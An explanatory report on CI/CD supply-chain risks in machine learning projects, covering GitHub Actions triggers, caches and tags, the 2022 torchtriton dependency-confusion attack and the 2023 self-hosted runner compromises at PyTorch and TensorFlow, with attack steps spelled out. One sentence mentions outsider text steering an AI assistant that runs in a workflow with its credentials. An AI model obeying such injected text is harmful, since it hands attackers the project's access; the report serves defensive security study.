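# Supply-chain attack surface of machine learning repositories and their CI pipelines

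## How a machine learning project is tested, built and released

Machine learning projects rely heavily on other people's software. A library for training neural networks typically needs dozens of other packages, a compiler, and the vendor's software for the graphics processor (GPU) it runs on, and many other projects depend on the library. In a supply-chain attack, the attacker exploits these dependencies by altering something that other people will later download and run, instead of attacking each of them directly. The automated systems that test, build and release a project's code are attractive targets because they run code from many outside sources every day and often hold the credentials for publishing to users.

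A project's attack surface is the set of places where someone outside the project can influence what its automated systems run or what it releases. These include proposed code changes, packages that the tests install, model files that the tests download and, less obviously, the titles of bug reports, if a script uses them. The danger at each place depends mostly on which credentials the outsider's code can reach from there.

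A project keeps its code in a repository, a folder with a full history of changes. Each recorded change is a commit. Git, the program that keeps the history, identifies each commit by a hash, a long string computed from the commit's contents. A branch is a line of development, and the default branch is usually called "main". A tag is a readable label, such as v2.1, that points to one commit. Many of the best-known machine learning repositories are on GitHub, a hosting platform owned by Microsoft.

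A project's continuous integration (CI) pipeline automatically tests, builds and releases its code. The term CI here includes continuous delivery. GitHub's own CI service, GitHub Actions, dates from 2019. *Beyond the YAML File* (Khatami, Brandt and Zaidman, 2026) calls it the dominant CI tool on GitHub and cites earlier work that found it in 37% of popular projects and in up to 57% of repositories in the most popular programming languages. Other CI services have much the same parts under different names.

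### From a proposed change to a release

Suppose a student finds a bug in the way a library for training image models loads pictures. The student has no write access to the repository, so they copy it to their own account (a fork), fix the bug there and open a pull request, which is a request to the maintainers to merge the change. This is called a fork pull request, and anyone with a GitHub account can open one on a public repository.

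Opening the pull request starts one or more workflows. A workflow is a file in the repository that lists the jobs to run when a given event, called the trigger, occurs. Other common triggers are a push (new commits arriving on a branch), a schedule, a new release and a comment on an issue. The mix of triggers varies widely between projects. Of the 1,000 runs that Khatami and colleagues collected for an editor extension from Amazon Web Services, 878 started on a schedule and 78 from pull requests. For BOUT-dev, a physics simulation framework, 489 runs started from pushes and 477 from pull requests. A scheduled run can start without any new change in the repository, and it can download outside components that have changed since the day before without anyone watching.

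GitHub may hold the run for a newcomer's pull request until a maintainer approves it. One setting requires approval only for first-time contributors. OWASP, a software security non-profit, warns in its *GitHub Actions Security Cheat Sheet* that an attacker can get around this setting by first submitting a genuine typo fix, then putting the malicious change in the next pull request. TechRepublic's *GitHub Automatically Holds Suspicious Actions Runs, but Repository Owners Must Approve Them* reports that GitHub also holds runs that look suspicious until someone on the project approves them.

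Once the run may start, GitHub sends each job to a runner, the machine that runs it. The student's change might start two jobs side by side, one to check the code's formatting and one to run the tests. GitHub's own runners are fresh virtual machines with Linux, Windows or macOS, so anything a job leaves behind disappears with the machine. A project can instead supply its own machine, called a self-hosted runner, often to get GPUs or unusual processors. A self-hosted runner may stay up for months, so code from one job can still be on it when the next job runs. An ephemeral runner avoids this because its operator destroys it after one job. *Secure use*, GitHub's guide to safe workflows, advises that public repositories should almost never use self-hosted runners, because any user can open a pull request and so get code onto the machine.

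Just before each job begins, GitHub also gives it a job token (GITHUB_TOKEN in the workflow file), a short-lived credential for acting on the repository. The token's permissions determine whether the job can only read the code or also write commits, post comments and change releases. The token expires when the job ends, and lasts at most six hours on GitHub's own runners or 24 hours on self-hosted ones. A workflow can also read secrets, which are stored credentials such as cloud keys and publishing tokens. Secrets usually outlive the job by months or years, so a thief can keep using them until somebody notices and replaces them.

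The job then runs its steps in order. Each step either runs a command written in the workflow file or calls an action. An action is a reusable step, often from a third party, that the workflow identifies by name and version. *Unpacking Security Scanners for GitHub Actions Workflows* (Fares, Gamage and Baudry, 2026) reprints a small workflow from Excalidraw, a drawing program. Its one job has two steps. The first calls GitHub's own checkout action, which copies the code onto the runner. The second calls an action from a separate account to measure the size of the finished program, and passes that action the job token.

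In the student's case, the test job might call the checkout action, call another action to set up Python, install the library's dependencies and run the tests. By then one machine has run code from at least four parties: GitHub, the owner of the setup action, the developers of the installed packages, and the student. A pull request can change the tests themselves, the build script, the configuration files and the list of dependencies, so running the tests means running whatever the student wrote. The pipeline is meant to do this, and it is safe as long as the machine holds nothing worth stealing. But the steps of a job are not strongly isolated from each other, so code from one step can often read what a later step will use, or replace a file that the later step will execute.

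Outsiders also supply text, such as a pull request's title or branch name. Some workflows paste this text directly into a command, and the runner may then execute part of it as if a maintainer had written it. In a newer variant that OWASP describes, a workflow uses an AI assistant to sort bug reports or review changes, and an outsider's text can steer the assistant, which acts with the workflow's credentials.

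Installing and compiling take time, so jobs often save files in a cache for later runs to restore. A later run may have far more rights than the one that saved the files. GitHub's *Read-only Actions cache for untrusted triggers* (2026) describes an attack in which an outsider influences a workflow that can write to the default branch's cache. A trusted workflow later restores the altered files and runs them, and the outsider's code can then reach production secrets. Since June 2026, GitHub has by default given runs started by untrusted triggers read-only access to that cache. Those runs can still read it, so GitHub's *Dependency caching* tells projects never to store secrets in a cache and to treat restored files as untrusted.

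Suppose the tests pass and a maintainer merges the change. The merge is a push to the default branch, and the workflows it triggers can run with write access and secrets because the code now counts as the project's own. Some weeks later, the maintainers publish a new version, which triggers the release workflow. This workflow builds wheels, which are prebuilt Python package files, often specific to an operating system, processor and Python version. It then uploads them to a package index, a server from which installers download packages. PyPI is Python's public index. The workflow may also build a container image, which bundles the library with the system software around it, and upload it to a container registry, a similar server for images.

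This last workflow is the most valuable to an attacker because it needs permission to publish to the package index and the registry, and may also need a key for signing releases. The Apache Software Foundation, which hosts several hundred open-source projects, lists signing keys first among the things a pipeline must protect, followed by the main branch (against unreviewed commits) and credentials for outside services. Many projects build in one job and upload in another, so that compilers and build tools never share a machine with the publishing credential. This protects the credential but not the contents of the release, since a tampered build tool can alter the wheel before the upload job receives it.

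### Who controls a version tag

Workflows usually name an action by a tag, such as v4. On every run, GitHub looks up the commit the tag points to and sends that code to the runner. The action's owner can move the tag to another commit. Owners routinely move v4 to the newest release in the 4 series so that users receive corrections without editing anything. Whoever controls the action's repository on the day of the run therefore decides what runs, whether that is the owner or someone who has broken into the owner's account. Moving the tag changes no file in the repository that calls the action, so its maintainers have nothing to review.

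The new code runs with the rights of the job that called it. GitHub warns that a single compromised action could access all the secrets configured on a repository, and may be able to write to it with the job token. A popular action runs in thousands of pipelines, and moving one tag can change the code that all of them run.

Pinning means naming a dependency by an identifier that cannot change, such as a full commit hash, instead of a movable tag. Git computes the hash from the contents, so different code has a different hash. However, a pinned action may call other actions by tag, and its hash does not fix their versions. In mid-October, GitHub previewed a lockfile that records the exact commit of each action, including actions called by other actions (GitHub, 2026), and made it generally available two weeks later (GitHub, 2026). OWASP also points out that GitHub will run a commit that exists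 only in someone's fork of the action's repository, so a maintainer has to check where a hash comes from before adopting it.

A hash or lockfile does not show that the recorded code is safe, and a pinned version does not receive later fixes. Tags are still very common. *GitHub Actions security in Python packages* (2026) counted 85,774 repositories of PyPI packages whose workflows used at least one unpinned action.

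### Ordinary and privileged pull request triggers

GitHub has two similarly named triggers for pull requests, `pull_request` and `pull_request_target`. With `pull_request`, the ordinary one, GitHub takes the workflow file from a trial merge of the contributor's version into the project's, so the contributor can change the workflow as well as the code. To limit the damage, GitHub gives the job a read-only token and no other secrets when the pull request comes from a fork, according to its *Securely using pull_request_target*. On a GitHub-hosted runner, malicious code can run for a few hours on a machine that is then discarded. A self-hosted runner removes much of that protection, because the machine may hold credentials or be inside a company's network.

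A privileged trigger lets outsiders start a workflow that runs with the repository's own rights and secrets. The main example is pull_request_target, which exists for chores that need write access, such as labelling a stranger's pull request or posting a test result on it. GitHub takes the workflow file from the project's default branch, and takes the code from there too unless the workflow specifies otherwise. By default, the extra rights are safe because the stranger's code isn't used in the run.

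A workflow triggered by pull_request_target becomes unsafe when it fetches a contributor's code and then runs any part of it, such as a test, build script or installation, because that code then has access to the repository's token and secrets. Fetching the code without running it does no harm. Security researchers call this a "pwn request", from hacker slang for taking something over. Maintainers usually set up workflows this way for a practical reason. For example, the tests may need a password for a private package server, which only the privileged trigger supplies. Large files can be another reason. According to the Apache Software Foundation, Apache Airflow, a scheduler for data pipelines, used pull_request_target to share 2 GB images between pull request runs until a colleague's GitHub action provided a way to store them without it.

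The same mistake is possible in workflows that start when someone comments on an issue (issue_comment) or when another workflow finishes (workflow_run), because both can run with full rights. The pull_request_target and issue_comment triggers bypass the approval step described earlier.

GitHub has reduced this risk during 2026. In June, GitHub (2026) released a version of its checkout action that by default refuses to fetch a fork's proposed code in pull_request_target workflows and some workflow_run workflows. It does not stop workflows that fetch the code with an ordinary command, or workflows triggered by a comment. GitHub's *pull_request_target blocked by default December 2* (2026) announced a broader measure, under which public repositories would block the trigger unless their administrators explicitly allow it. Private repositories keep the old behaviour. GitHub postponed the change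 from 2 November to 2 December, with two two-hour trial periods in between.

### What machine learning adds

Everything so far also applies to other software, such as a web framework or a drawing program. Machine learning projects add hardware requirements, long jobs, large downloads and an unusually large number of release files.

A test on an ordinary processor cannot show whether code written for a GPU works, so projects with such code need runners with GPUs. GitHub rents some out, but a project that needs several GPUs in one machine, chips from a different vendor, or a lower bill connects its own machines, known as self-hosted runners. Providing a fresh machine for every job is harder with this equipment, because the software images run to many gigabytes and an expensive GPU sits idle while its machine reinstalls. Projects therefore have a reason to use long-lived self-hosted runners,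 where untrusted code can do the most harm.

Some workflows also train or evaluate models. A short training run on a small dataset can catch errors that ordinary tests miss, and an evaluation run can show whether a change has made a model worse. These jobs often need a key for the cloud storage that holds the data, a login for the service that records results, and a token for uploading the finished model. If the evaluation calls a commercial language model, the job also needs a key to a paid account, and OWASP lists as a risk an attacker repeatedly triggering runs to increase the bill. GitHub can refresh the job token for at most 24 hours, and it recommends a personal access token or another method for longer jobs. A personal token belongs to a user and, unless that user restricts it carefully, may also give access to other repositories and remain valid long after the job ends.

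Tests and training runs also download models and data. Projects often fetch these by name from a public hub such as Hugging Face, and they get the newest revision unless they specify one. A model's owner can therefore change what a project downloads, just as an action's owner can change what a workflow runs by moving a tag. Files in Python's pickle format, for years the usual format for PyTorch models, can contain instructions that execute when a program loads the file. PyTorch has restricted this by default since early 2025, and newer formats such as safetensors cannot contain such instructions, but some models still come with Python code that the loading program has to run. Data files seldom contain code, but a changed dataset can still alter what a model learns or whether an evaluation passes.

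### A build matrix

A wheel that contains compiled code works only on the systems the project built it for, so a project that supports many systems has to release many wheels. Maintainers handle this with a build matrix. The workflow lists the values for each dimension, and GitHub creates one job for every combination. If the image library supports three operating systems, five Python versions and four accelerator targets, the matrix produces 3 × 5 × 4 = 60 jobs. The four targets could be CPU only, two versions of CUDA (NVIDIA's software for programming its GPUs) and ROCm (AMD's counterpart).

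The maintainers exclude pointless combinations. CUDA and ROCm do not support current macOS, which removes three targets for each of the five Python versions, or 15 jobs. If the maintainers also exclude ROCm on Windows, that removes five more and leaves 40 jobs: 20 for Linux, 15 for Windows and 5 for macOS.

| Dimension | Values in the example | Outside components | Credentials it may require |
|---|---|---|---|
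| Operating system | Linux, Windows, macOS | Runner images, compilers and system packages; for Linux, often a container image with older system libraries, so that the wheel works widely | Signing keys, if the project also ships installers |
| Python version | 3.11 to 3.15 | A build of each Python version, the action that installs it, and the releases of build tools and dependencies that suit it | Usually none |
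| Accelerator target | Processor only, two CUDA versions, ROCm | Toolkits, mathematical libraries and base images from NVIDIA and AMD; GPU machines for the tests | Keys for starting GPU machines, registry logins, an upload key for a separate package index |

The number of jobs is a poor measure of the attack surface. All forty jobs come from one workflow file and call mostly the same actions, so the number of outside suppliers grows roughly with the sum of the values in the table, while the number of jobs grows with their product. Adding a sixth Python version would create eight more jobs (four on Linux, three on Windows, one on macOS) and perhaps no new supplier. Adding an accelerator from a third vendor, on Linux only, would create five jobs but would bring in another company's toolkit, another base image and probably a self-hosted machine with its own keys. A second processor type, such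 as Arm, falls in between because it needs either different runners or an emulator, which is one more outside component.

The size of the build matrix matters indirectly. Compiling GPU code can take hours, so maintainers with forty slow jobs have a strong reason to share caches between them. Nobody will inspect forty wheels by hand before a release either, so an altered wheel for an uncommon combination could easily go unnoticed.

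Accelerator targets also complicate publication, because the established filename format for wheels has fields for the Python version, operating system and processor, but none for the CUDA or ROCm version. An installer therefore can't distinguish two wheels that differ only in their accelerator software. Projects have commonly dealt with this by running a separate package index for each accelerator target, which requires storage and another upload credential. Users then have to point the installer at the project's index, often in addition to PyPI, because the library's ordinary dependencies are still there.

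## PyTorch's nightly builds and the false torchtriton package, December 2022

In the last week of 2022, an attacker took data from people installing PyTorch, one of the most widely used libraries for training neural networks. The attacker exploited the arrangement just described, in which users search a project's own index alongside PyPI. Unlike the people who later took over PyTorch's build machines, this attacker needed no access to the project's systems and only had to register an unused name on PyPI.

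### Why PyTorch has its own indexes

Size is another reason for projects to host their own wheels, besides the missing filename field for CUDA versions. GPU libraries contain compiled code for several generations of GPU. The rules for portable Linux wheels also lead projects to bundle many of the libraries they depend on, which for deep learning include NVIDIA's large cuDNN. pypackaging-native, a guide to packaging compiled Python code, lists the resulting sizes as 588 MB for a TensorFlow 2.11.0 wheel and 890 MB for a PyTorch 1.13.0 wheel, both from late 2022.

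PyPI's *Storage Limits* gives far lower defaults of 100 MB per file and 10 GB per project, so eleven wheels of PyTorch's size would almost fill a project's space. Administrators can raise both limits. Under PyPI's guidelines, they generally agree to large increases for compiled GPU code but generally refuse increases to projects that publish nightly builds, which are automatic builds of the newest code for people who want to try it before a release. One exception is TensorFlow's main nightly package, which occupies 665 GB, more than any other project in PyPI's statistics. PyTorch's main package occupies 271 GB. Some projects shrink their packages instead. NVIDIA reduced the size of its machine learning library cuML until PyPI could host it, though the wheel for CUDA 12 is still about 470 MB.

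PyTorch's maintainers publish the default stable build on PyPI and host nightlies and builds for other CUDA versions on PyTorch's own servers, according to a reply in the forum thread *--index-url to install pytorch*.

### How pip picked the wrong package

In December 2022, PyTorch's nightly builds depended on a package named torchtriton, which contained Triton, a compiler for GPU code. PyTorch offered torchtriton only on its nightly index, and nobody had registered the name on PyPI. Users installed the nightly builds with pip, Python's standard installer, using PyTorch's index in addition to PyPI, according to adamcysec's *PyTorch Dependency Confusion Attack*.

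In a dependency confusion attack, the installer fetches a package from a different index than the user expected, because both indexes have a package with the same name. Stufft (2023), in *PEP 708*, one of the design documents through which Python's developers agree on standards, sets out how pip looks for a file:

1. pip lists the files available under the requested name on every index it has.
2. If the user has supplied a list of expected hashes, pip drops all files that do not match.
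3. pip drops files meant for another operating system, processor or Python version.
4. From what is left, pip takes the best match, normally the highest version, whichever index it comes from.

Until 25 December, the first step found torchtriton only on PyTorch's index. Once the attacker's package appeared on PyPI, the list included files from two unrelated owners. None of the four steps checks whether two packages with the same name come from the same people.

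Accounts differ slightly on why pip installed the false package. PyTorch (2022) explained in its advisory that PyPI takes precedence over other indexes. Sarahan (2024), in *PEP 766*, writes that pip has no order of precedence because it merges the indexes before comparing versions. If so, the attacker needed a version that pip would rank above PyTorch's own, which is easy because uploaders choose their version numbers. For example, if PyTorch's index has version 2.0 of a package and a stranger uploads version 3.0 to PyPI, pip installs 3.0. The advisory gives no version numbers for torchtriton, but Sarahan's account fits pip's documented search better.

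The second step would have stopped the attack for anyone with a list of hashes. But people who install nightlies usually want the newest versions, so they have little reason to keep such a list.

The attack reached a narrow group. PyTorch's stable releases did not depend on torchtriton, and among the nightly builds, only the Linux packages installed with pip included it as a dependency. Security researcher Paul Ducklin noted in an analysis for the security company Sophos that the malicious program was a 64-bit Linux executable (Ducklin, in *PyTorch*). The program ran when Python code imported the triton package, not on installation, and PyTorch did not import triton by default.

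BleepingComputer, a security news site, counted more than 2,300 downloads, according to SC Magazine's *Popular machine learning framework PyTorch compromised with malicious dependency*. This is a poor measure of victims, because one machine can download a package several times and some people who downloaded it will never have imported triton. Still, the people affected were unusually valuable targets. Ducklin pointed out that nightly users include developers of PyTorch and of software built on it, who may have keys to their companies' build and production servers. A scheduled CI pipeline that tests a library against PyTorch's nightlies could also have fetched the false package over the holidays, with nobody at work to notice.

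### The stolen data and the uploader's explanation

The program collected the machine's name, the user's name, the current directory, the network's name servers and all environment variables. It also read the list of user accounts, the user's Git settings, everything in the folder for SSH keys (used to log in to other machines) and up to 1,000 files from the home directory, skipping any file of about 100 KB or more. Environment variables are especially sensitive in CI because workflows often use them to pass secrets to jobs. Dark Reading's *Cyberattackers Torch Python Machine Learning Project* listed password hashes among the collected data, but the account list on a modern Linux system does not contain them, as Ducklin explained.

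The program split the data into pieces, hid each piece in a domain name, and looked up those names through DNS, which carried the data to a server the attacker controlled. Networks that filter ordinary uploads often let DNS lookups through. PyTorch described the data as encrypted, but Ducklin found the key inside the program, so anyone with a copy of the program and a recording of the traffic could read the data.

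PyTorch's maintainers said they learned of the package at about 16:40 GMT on Friday 30 December, and they published their advisory the next day. They did not say who had told them. According to Ducklin, a harmless package replaced the malicious one at 08:38 UTC on the 30th, about eight hours before the maintainers said they knew of the problem. California time is eight hours behind UTC in winter, so a mislabelled time zone may explain the discrepancy.

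The maintainers renamed the dependency to pytorch-triton and registered an empty package under that name on PyPI to keep others from taking it. They also withdrew the nightly packages that depended on torchtriton, and asked PyPI's security team to delete the malicious version and give them ownership of the old name. A participant in PyTorch's forum thread *Compromised PyTorch-nightly dependency chain between December 25th and December 30th, 2022* wrote that empty packages are the usual protection against this kind of attack and that NVIDIA uses them too. This method protects only the names that a project remembers to reserve.

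The uploader claimed to be a security researcher. The package's PyPI page described it as a copy for finding dependency confusion vulnerabilities and linked to the real package. In a later statement that Dark Reading quoted, the uploader denied any intention "to steal someone's secrets". The uploader also claimed to have notified Facebook, where PyTorch originated, on 29 December, and to have sent reports to other companies through HackerOne, a service for reporting vulnerabilities. Wiz's *Malicious PyTorch dependency 'torchtriton' on PyPI* reported the uploader's claim to have deleted the data, which nobody had verified at the time.

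Some commentators then called the incident a false alarm. Ducklin objected that the program had deliberately taken people's data and sent it in a form that others on the network could decode. The uploader's notice also undercuts the research explanation. According to Security Affairs' *PyTorch compromised to demonstrate dependency confusion attack on Python environments*, a message on the domain that received the data mentioned only details about the machine, such as its name and the current directory. Those details would have been enough to show which companies were vulnerable, without taking SSH keys or a thousand personal files. The keys' owners had to replace them whatever the uploader's motives.

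### What has changed in the installers

PyTorch's maintainers have since fixed this problem for their own users. The command on their installation page now makes pip search only PyTorch's index, instead of searching it alongside PyPI. PyTorch's *Do not use `--extra-index-url` in testing wheels* made the same change in the scripts that test new wheels. PyTorch's index therefore has to contain every package that PyTorch needs. According to *PEP 817* (Dekhtiar, Górny and colleagues, 2025), the team had to create a complete mirror of its dependencies, which is a lot for a smaller project to maintain. In *Change in location of our nightly wheel index*, Modular, the company behind the Mojo programming language, still instructs pip users to add its nightly index as an extra one.

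A general fix would require a change to pip. Stufft proposed that pip stop with an error when it finds the same package name on several indexes, unless the indexes have declared that the packages belong together. A ban on merging packages from different indexes would have been simpler but would have broken legitimate uses such as mirrors and piwheels, an index that adds prebuilt files for small computers to projects already on PyPI.

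Python's developers provisionally accepted the proposal in 2023, on condition that pip and at least one index other than PyPI implement it. PyPI added its part in 2024, but the work then stalled. No installer read the declarations and hardly any index published them, so neither installer developers nor index operators had much to gain by going first. A PyPI administrator found 880 declarations, of which 813 were links to source code and only 13 pointed to another index, seven of them from a single user. Paul Moore, who had the authority to decide, rejected the proposal in spring 2026 after a discussion titled *Proposal: Withdraw/reject PEP 708*.

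Moore and several others in that discussion favoured index priority, under which the installer searches the indexes in a fixed order and stops at the first one with a suitable file. uv, a newer installer, already works this way, with PyPI last in the order. In December 2022, a uv-style search would have found torchtriton on PyTorch's index and stopped there. uv users can also tie a package to a particular index. For pip, index priority was still only a plan in spring 2026.

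Index priority has its own weaknesses. If the preferred index lacks a package, or has no version that suits the user's machine, the installer moves on to PyPI, where a stranger may own the name. The same can happen when the preferred index is offline, so Sarahan recommends that installers stop with an error in that case. Users may also miss security fixes, because the installer chooses an old version on the preferred index over a new one on PyPI. Users must also trust whoever runs the preferred index, since that operator can supply any package, including ones they meant to get from PyPI.

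### Wheel variants

Work on Python's packaging standards in 2025 and 2026 has addressed the reason for the separate indexes. Wheel variants, an extension of the wheel format, let a project publish several builds of one version under one name on one index, and let the installer choose among them. PyTorch publishes seven builds of each release, including several for different CUDA versions, according to the *PEP 817* discussion thread.

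A variant wheel has an extra label in its filename, such as cu130 for CUDA 13.0, and contains a file that lists its requirements, such as the oldest CUDA version and the GPU models it supports. The index publishes these lists for all the wheels of a release. Once the installer has chosen a version, it uses a "provider", which is either a fixed list or a small program that checks which requirements the machine meets. NVIDIA's provider would look for a suitable GPU and CUDA version. The installer rules out the wheels that cannot run and picks the best of the rest. Users can also supply a description of the target machine, for example when a CI job has no GPU but builds container images for machines that do.

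A project with all its builds on PyPI would no longer have to send users of stable releases to a second index, so two owners could not offer competing packages under the same name. Variants would also reduce the pressure to create a separate package name for each accelerator. Dekhtiar and colleagues count 55 names that the CuPy project has registered for its GPU library, most of them never used. They warn that users accustomed to such names might trust a malicious package called numpy-cuda.

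PyTorch has offered experimental support for wheel variants since version 2.8, but the standard is unfinished. By October 2026 only the first of its four detailed specifications, *PEP 825*, had been provisionally accepted, and that acceptance becomes final only when the whole series is accepted. Dekhtiar and colleagues expect projects to keep publishing an ordinary wheel beside the variants for years, because older installers reject the new filenames. Projects could drop their separate indexes sooner, since the people who use them already follow the project's instructions, which the project can change.

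Variants don't solve the size problem, however. A project with 890 MB wheels would still need PyPI to raise its limits, which PyPI generally refuses to do for nightly builds. Many nightlies would probably stay on separate indexes, where the torchtriton confusion arose. Companies that keep private packages on an internal index would be as exposed as before.

Providers also bring a new risk. Installing a wheel does not run the package's code, because the installer only unpacks an archive. A provider that inspects the machine does run code, possibly from a third party, while the installer is still selecting what to install. If installers ran every provider that a wheel named, anyone could publish a wheel to run code on machines where it was only a candidate for installation. Dekhtiar and colleagues therefore want third-party providers to stay off unless the user enables them. But they also expect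 that users who are asked too often will approve everything, so they propose that installers include the common providers or trust a vetted list. Nobody has yet decided who would run that list.

Even a complete system of variants would protect only against packages from the wrong owner, not against malicious wheels that an attacker published under a project's real name.

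## Self-hosted test machines at PyTorch and TensorFlow, 2023 to 2024

In August 2023, eight months after the torchtriton attack, two security researchers obtained credentials that would have let them publish altered PyTorch files under the project's name. John Stawinski and Adnan Khan, then colleagues at the security company Praetorian, first became contributors by fixing a typo. Their next pull request ran on PyTorch's test machines without anyone's approval. Stawinski described the attack in a January 2024 blog post, *Playing with Fire*. Wiz (2024) lists a misconfiguration as the entry point, and the attack did not depend on a bug in PyTorch's code.

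### Why PyTorch kept its own machines

In 2023 PyTorch had more than 70 workflows and usually started over ten runs an hour. Testing much of its code requires specialised hardware such as GPUs, according to PyTorch's *Security Policy*. The project's self-hosted runners included machines with AMD GPUs, an Arm machine and a Windows machine. PyTorch rents most of its self-hosted runners from AWS, Amazon's cloud service, but not the AMD machines, according to its developer notes.

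PyTorch once rented a fresh machine for each Linux GPU job and returned it afterward. When capacity ran short, Eli Uriegas, in *Set linux gpu instances to be non-ephemeral*, switched to reusing the machines and accepted "unclean" ones as a tradeoff. Starting a fresh machine for every job also takes requests to both AWS and GitHub, which limit how many a customer can make, so Uriegas made many of the ordinary Linux machines persistent too, hoping to shorten the queues. PyTorch's *Migrate jobs from windows.4xlarge windows.4xlarge.nonephemeral instances* later moved Windows jobs to reused machines. PyTorch's developers knew that reused machines were dirtier and chose them because the alternative was a longer wait for every test.

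### A method first used on GitHub

Khan had worked out the method a month earlier on GitHub's own runner-images repository, which contains the build instructions for the virtual machines that GitHub provides to run users' jobs. Khan, who blogs as adnanthekhan, explained in *One Supply Chain Attack to Rule Them All* that the repository had persistent self-hosted runners and used GitHub's default setting, which requires approval only for first-time contributors. Khan's first pull request changed a single character. GitHub's staff merged it on 20 July 2023, and the next day a second pull request from Khan ran without approval. Khan does not blame the employees who merged the first one, since it was a correct fix.

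The second pull request still had to run on one of the persistent self-hosted machines. The workflow file specifies the runner, so Khan edited a formatting check that normally ran on GitHub's disposable machines to request the persistent ones instead. By default, a self-hosted runner accepts jobs from any workflow in its repository, including workflows from forks. A project can therefore be open to this attack even if none of its own workflows sends code from outside contributors to its self-hosted machines.

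Khan's program stayed on the machine after the job finished. When the nightly image build ran there, the program could read a job token with write access and administrator credentials for the system that managed some of GitHub's macOS build machines. Khan concluded that an attacker could have changed the main branch, and that GitHub would probably have released the altered images in its weekly update before anyone noticed. Most GitHub workflows run on those images. Khan did not try this, and concedes that only GitHub knows whether a later check would have caught the change. GitHub began fixing the problem three days after the report and paid Khan $20,000.

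### From a merged typo fix to stored credentials

Khan and Stawinski then looked for other organisations that had the same weakness and paid well for reports. They used Gato, a tool that Khan and other Praetorian staff had released in January 2023, which finds self-hosted runners by reading a repository's public workflow files and logs. Gato found several persistent runners at PyTorch. Past pull requests showed that workflows from previous contributors had run without approval, so PyTorch probably used GitHub's default setting.

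The researchers found a typo in a documentation file, and a maintainer merged their correction. GitHub calls anyone with a merged change a contributor. This status gives no write access, but under the default approval rule, GitHub trusts all of that person's later code because of it. The programmer Simon Willison (2024) suggested that GitHub make it more obvious to maintainers when an approval has this effect.

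The next pull request contained an altered workflow set to run on PyTorch's own machines. The researchers installed a second copy of GitHub's runner software on those machines and connected it to their own account. They had full administrator rights and could send commands over the same channel that PyTorch used for its tests, so a firewall that allowed the tests would also allow the researchers' commands.

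The researchers' own job came from a fork, so it gave them access to little worth stealing. But the machine went on to run other people's jobs, and the researchers waited until a scheduled workflow started on one of the AMD machines. That workflow's job token had extensive write permissions, and GitHub's checkout action had saved it in a file in the working copy, where anyone in control of the machine could read it. The token would expire at the end of the job, but PyTorch ran so many jobs that the researchers could take another.

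They first used a token to delete the logs of their own runs, which removed the most obvious evidence. They then added Stawinski's name to the title of the PyTorch 2.0.1 release on GitHub as harmless proof of access. The same permission would have let them attach a malicious program to the release and describe it as a ready-made build.

The most valuable credentials were in workflows that never ran on the compromised machines. A weekly workflow that ran on one of GitHub's disposable runners used two personal access tokens belonging to PyTorch's bots. The researchers could not edit the workflow file, because GitHub does not allow job tokens to be used for that, but the workflow ran a script from another folder, which they could change with the token. They created a new branch in PyTorch's repository, altered the script there and started the weekly workflow on that branch. GitHub supplied the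 secrets because the branch belonged to the project. The disposable runner gave no protection because the altered script arrived as part of the job.

The two tokens gave access to more than 93 repositories in the PyTorch organisation, many of them private, with administrator rights over several, as SecurityWeek's *New Class of CI/CD Attacks Could Have Led to PyTorch Supply Chain* also reported. The researchers took AWS keys in a similar way. These keys gave write access to storage that held PyTorch releases, though the researchers could not tell who downloaded files from it.

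The researchers also saw a way to get code into PyTorch's main branch, which required a review before a merge. An attacker could propose a change with one bot's token and approve it with the other's, and a third bot would then merge it. The researchers inferred from earlier pull requests that this would work but did not try it, so it is less certain than the rest. Any project that lets bots review code could plausibly be exposed to the same attack if someone steals two bots' tokens.

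### The report to Meta

PyTorch began at Meta and now belongs to the Linux Foundation, but security reports still went to Meta's bug bounty programme. The researchers reported the attack on 9 August 2023. On 16 October Meta told them it considered the problem mitigated, and the researchers replied the same day that they did not think it was fully fixed. After they asked more questions and sent a sharply worded complaint on 7 December, Meta paid them $5,000 on 15 December, plus 10% for the delay.

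Earlier in 2023, Marcus Young had already shown that an outsider could run code on one of PyTorch's self-hosted runners, and had received $10,000. He did not go on to seek credentials. Stawinski argued that PyTorch should have secured its runners after Young's report. That criticism seems fair, because the later attack began with the same kind of access. The payments are also hard to justify by severity, since the payment for the later demonstration, which reached PyTorch's releases, was roughly half of what Young received for reaching a single test machine.

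### TensorFlow

Eight days before reporting the PyTorch problem, the same researchers reported a similar one in TensorFlow, Google's machine learning library. Praetorian's *TensorFlow Supply Chain Compromise via Self-Hosted Runner Attack*, published in January 2024, describes what an attacker could have done. The researchers worked out the attack from TensorFlow's public workflow files, logs and pull requests, but did not carry it out because they did not want to disrupt Google's systems.

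| | PyTorch | TensorFlow |
|---|---|---|
| Persistent machines in the attack path | AMD GPU, Arm, Intel and Windows | Arm |
| Outsiders who needed approval | People with no earlier contribution | People with no earlier contribution |
| Job tokens of later jobs | Write access | Write access |
| Publishing credentials | AWS keys, taken by starting other workflows | PyPI token, used on the persistent machine |
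| Evidence | Researchers carried out the attack, without altering release files | Researchers analysed public files and logs |
| Reported | 9 August 2023, to Meta | 1 August 2023, to Google |

TensorFlow's arrangement was worse in one respect, because the workflow that uploaded Arm wheels to PyPI ran on a machine that outsiders' pull requests could also use. An intruder on that machine could have waited for the next upload and stolen the PyPI token directly, without going through another workflow. A PyPI token covers a whole project or account, not one processor type, so the intruder could also have used it to publish wheels for other processors.

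A third credential, a personal access token for TensorFlow's Jenkins bot, was in a workflow that ran on GitHub's machines. The workflow inserted a value supplied by whoever started it directly into a command, so someone with a stolen job token could have started it with a value that contained their own commands.

The TensorFlow case is weaker evidence than PyTorch's because nobody carried out the attack. The researchers could not tell from the logs, for example, whether the machine could reach Google's internal network. But they had already used the same technique successfully at GitHub, and Google accepted the report as a critical supply-chain vulnerability.

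Google also responded more quickly. In August it began requiring approval for every TensorFlow pull request from a fork, including those from earlier contributors, although it did not formally close the case until 20 December. TensorFlow also made the job token read-only for workflows on self-hosted runners. If a maintainer approves a malicious pull request by mistake, the intruder can still occupy the machine but can no longer use a job token from it to alter a release. Neither change removes a PyPI token from a shared machine, so a project that keeps one there also has to move its uploads elsewhere.

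### How unusual PyTorch was

PyTorch's settings were common. SecurityWeek reported that Khan and Stawinski had identified thousands of repositories open to the attack. The software security company Legit Security listed Microsoft's DeepSpeed, a library for training large models, as vulnerable, along with the blockchain company Chia Networks. *GitHub Actions exploitation* (Hugo Vincent, 2024) showed a similar weakness at the Haskell programming language project and at Scroll, another blockchain project. Khan and Stawinski presented their work in *Grand Theft Actions* at the hacker conference DEF CON in August 2024. By then, according to Praetorian's summary, they had submitted dozens of reports and earned over $250,000.

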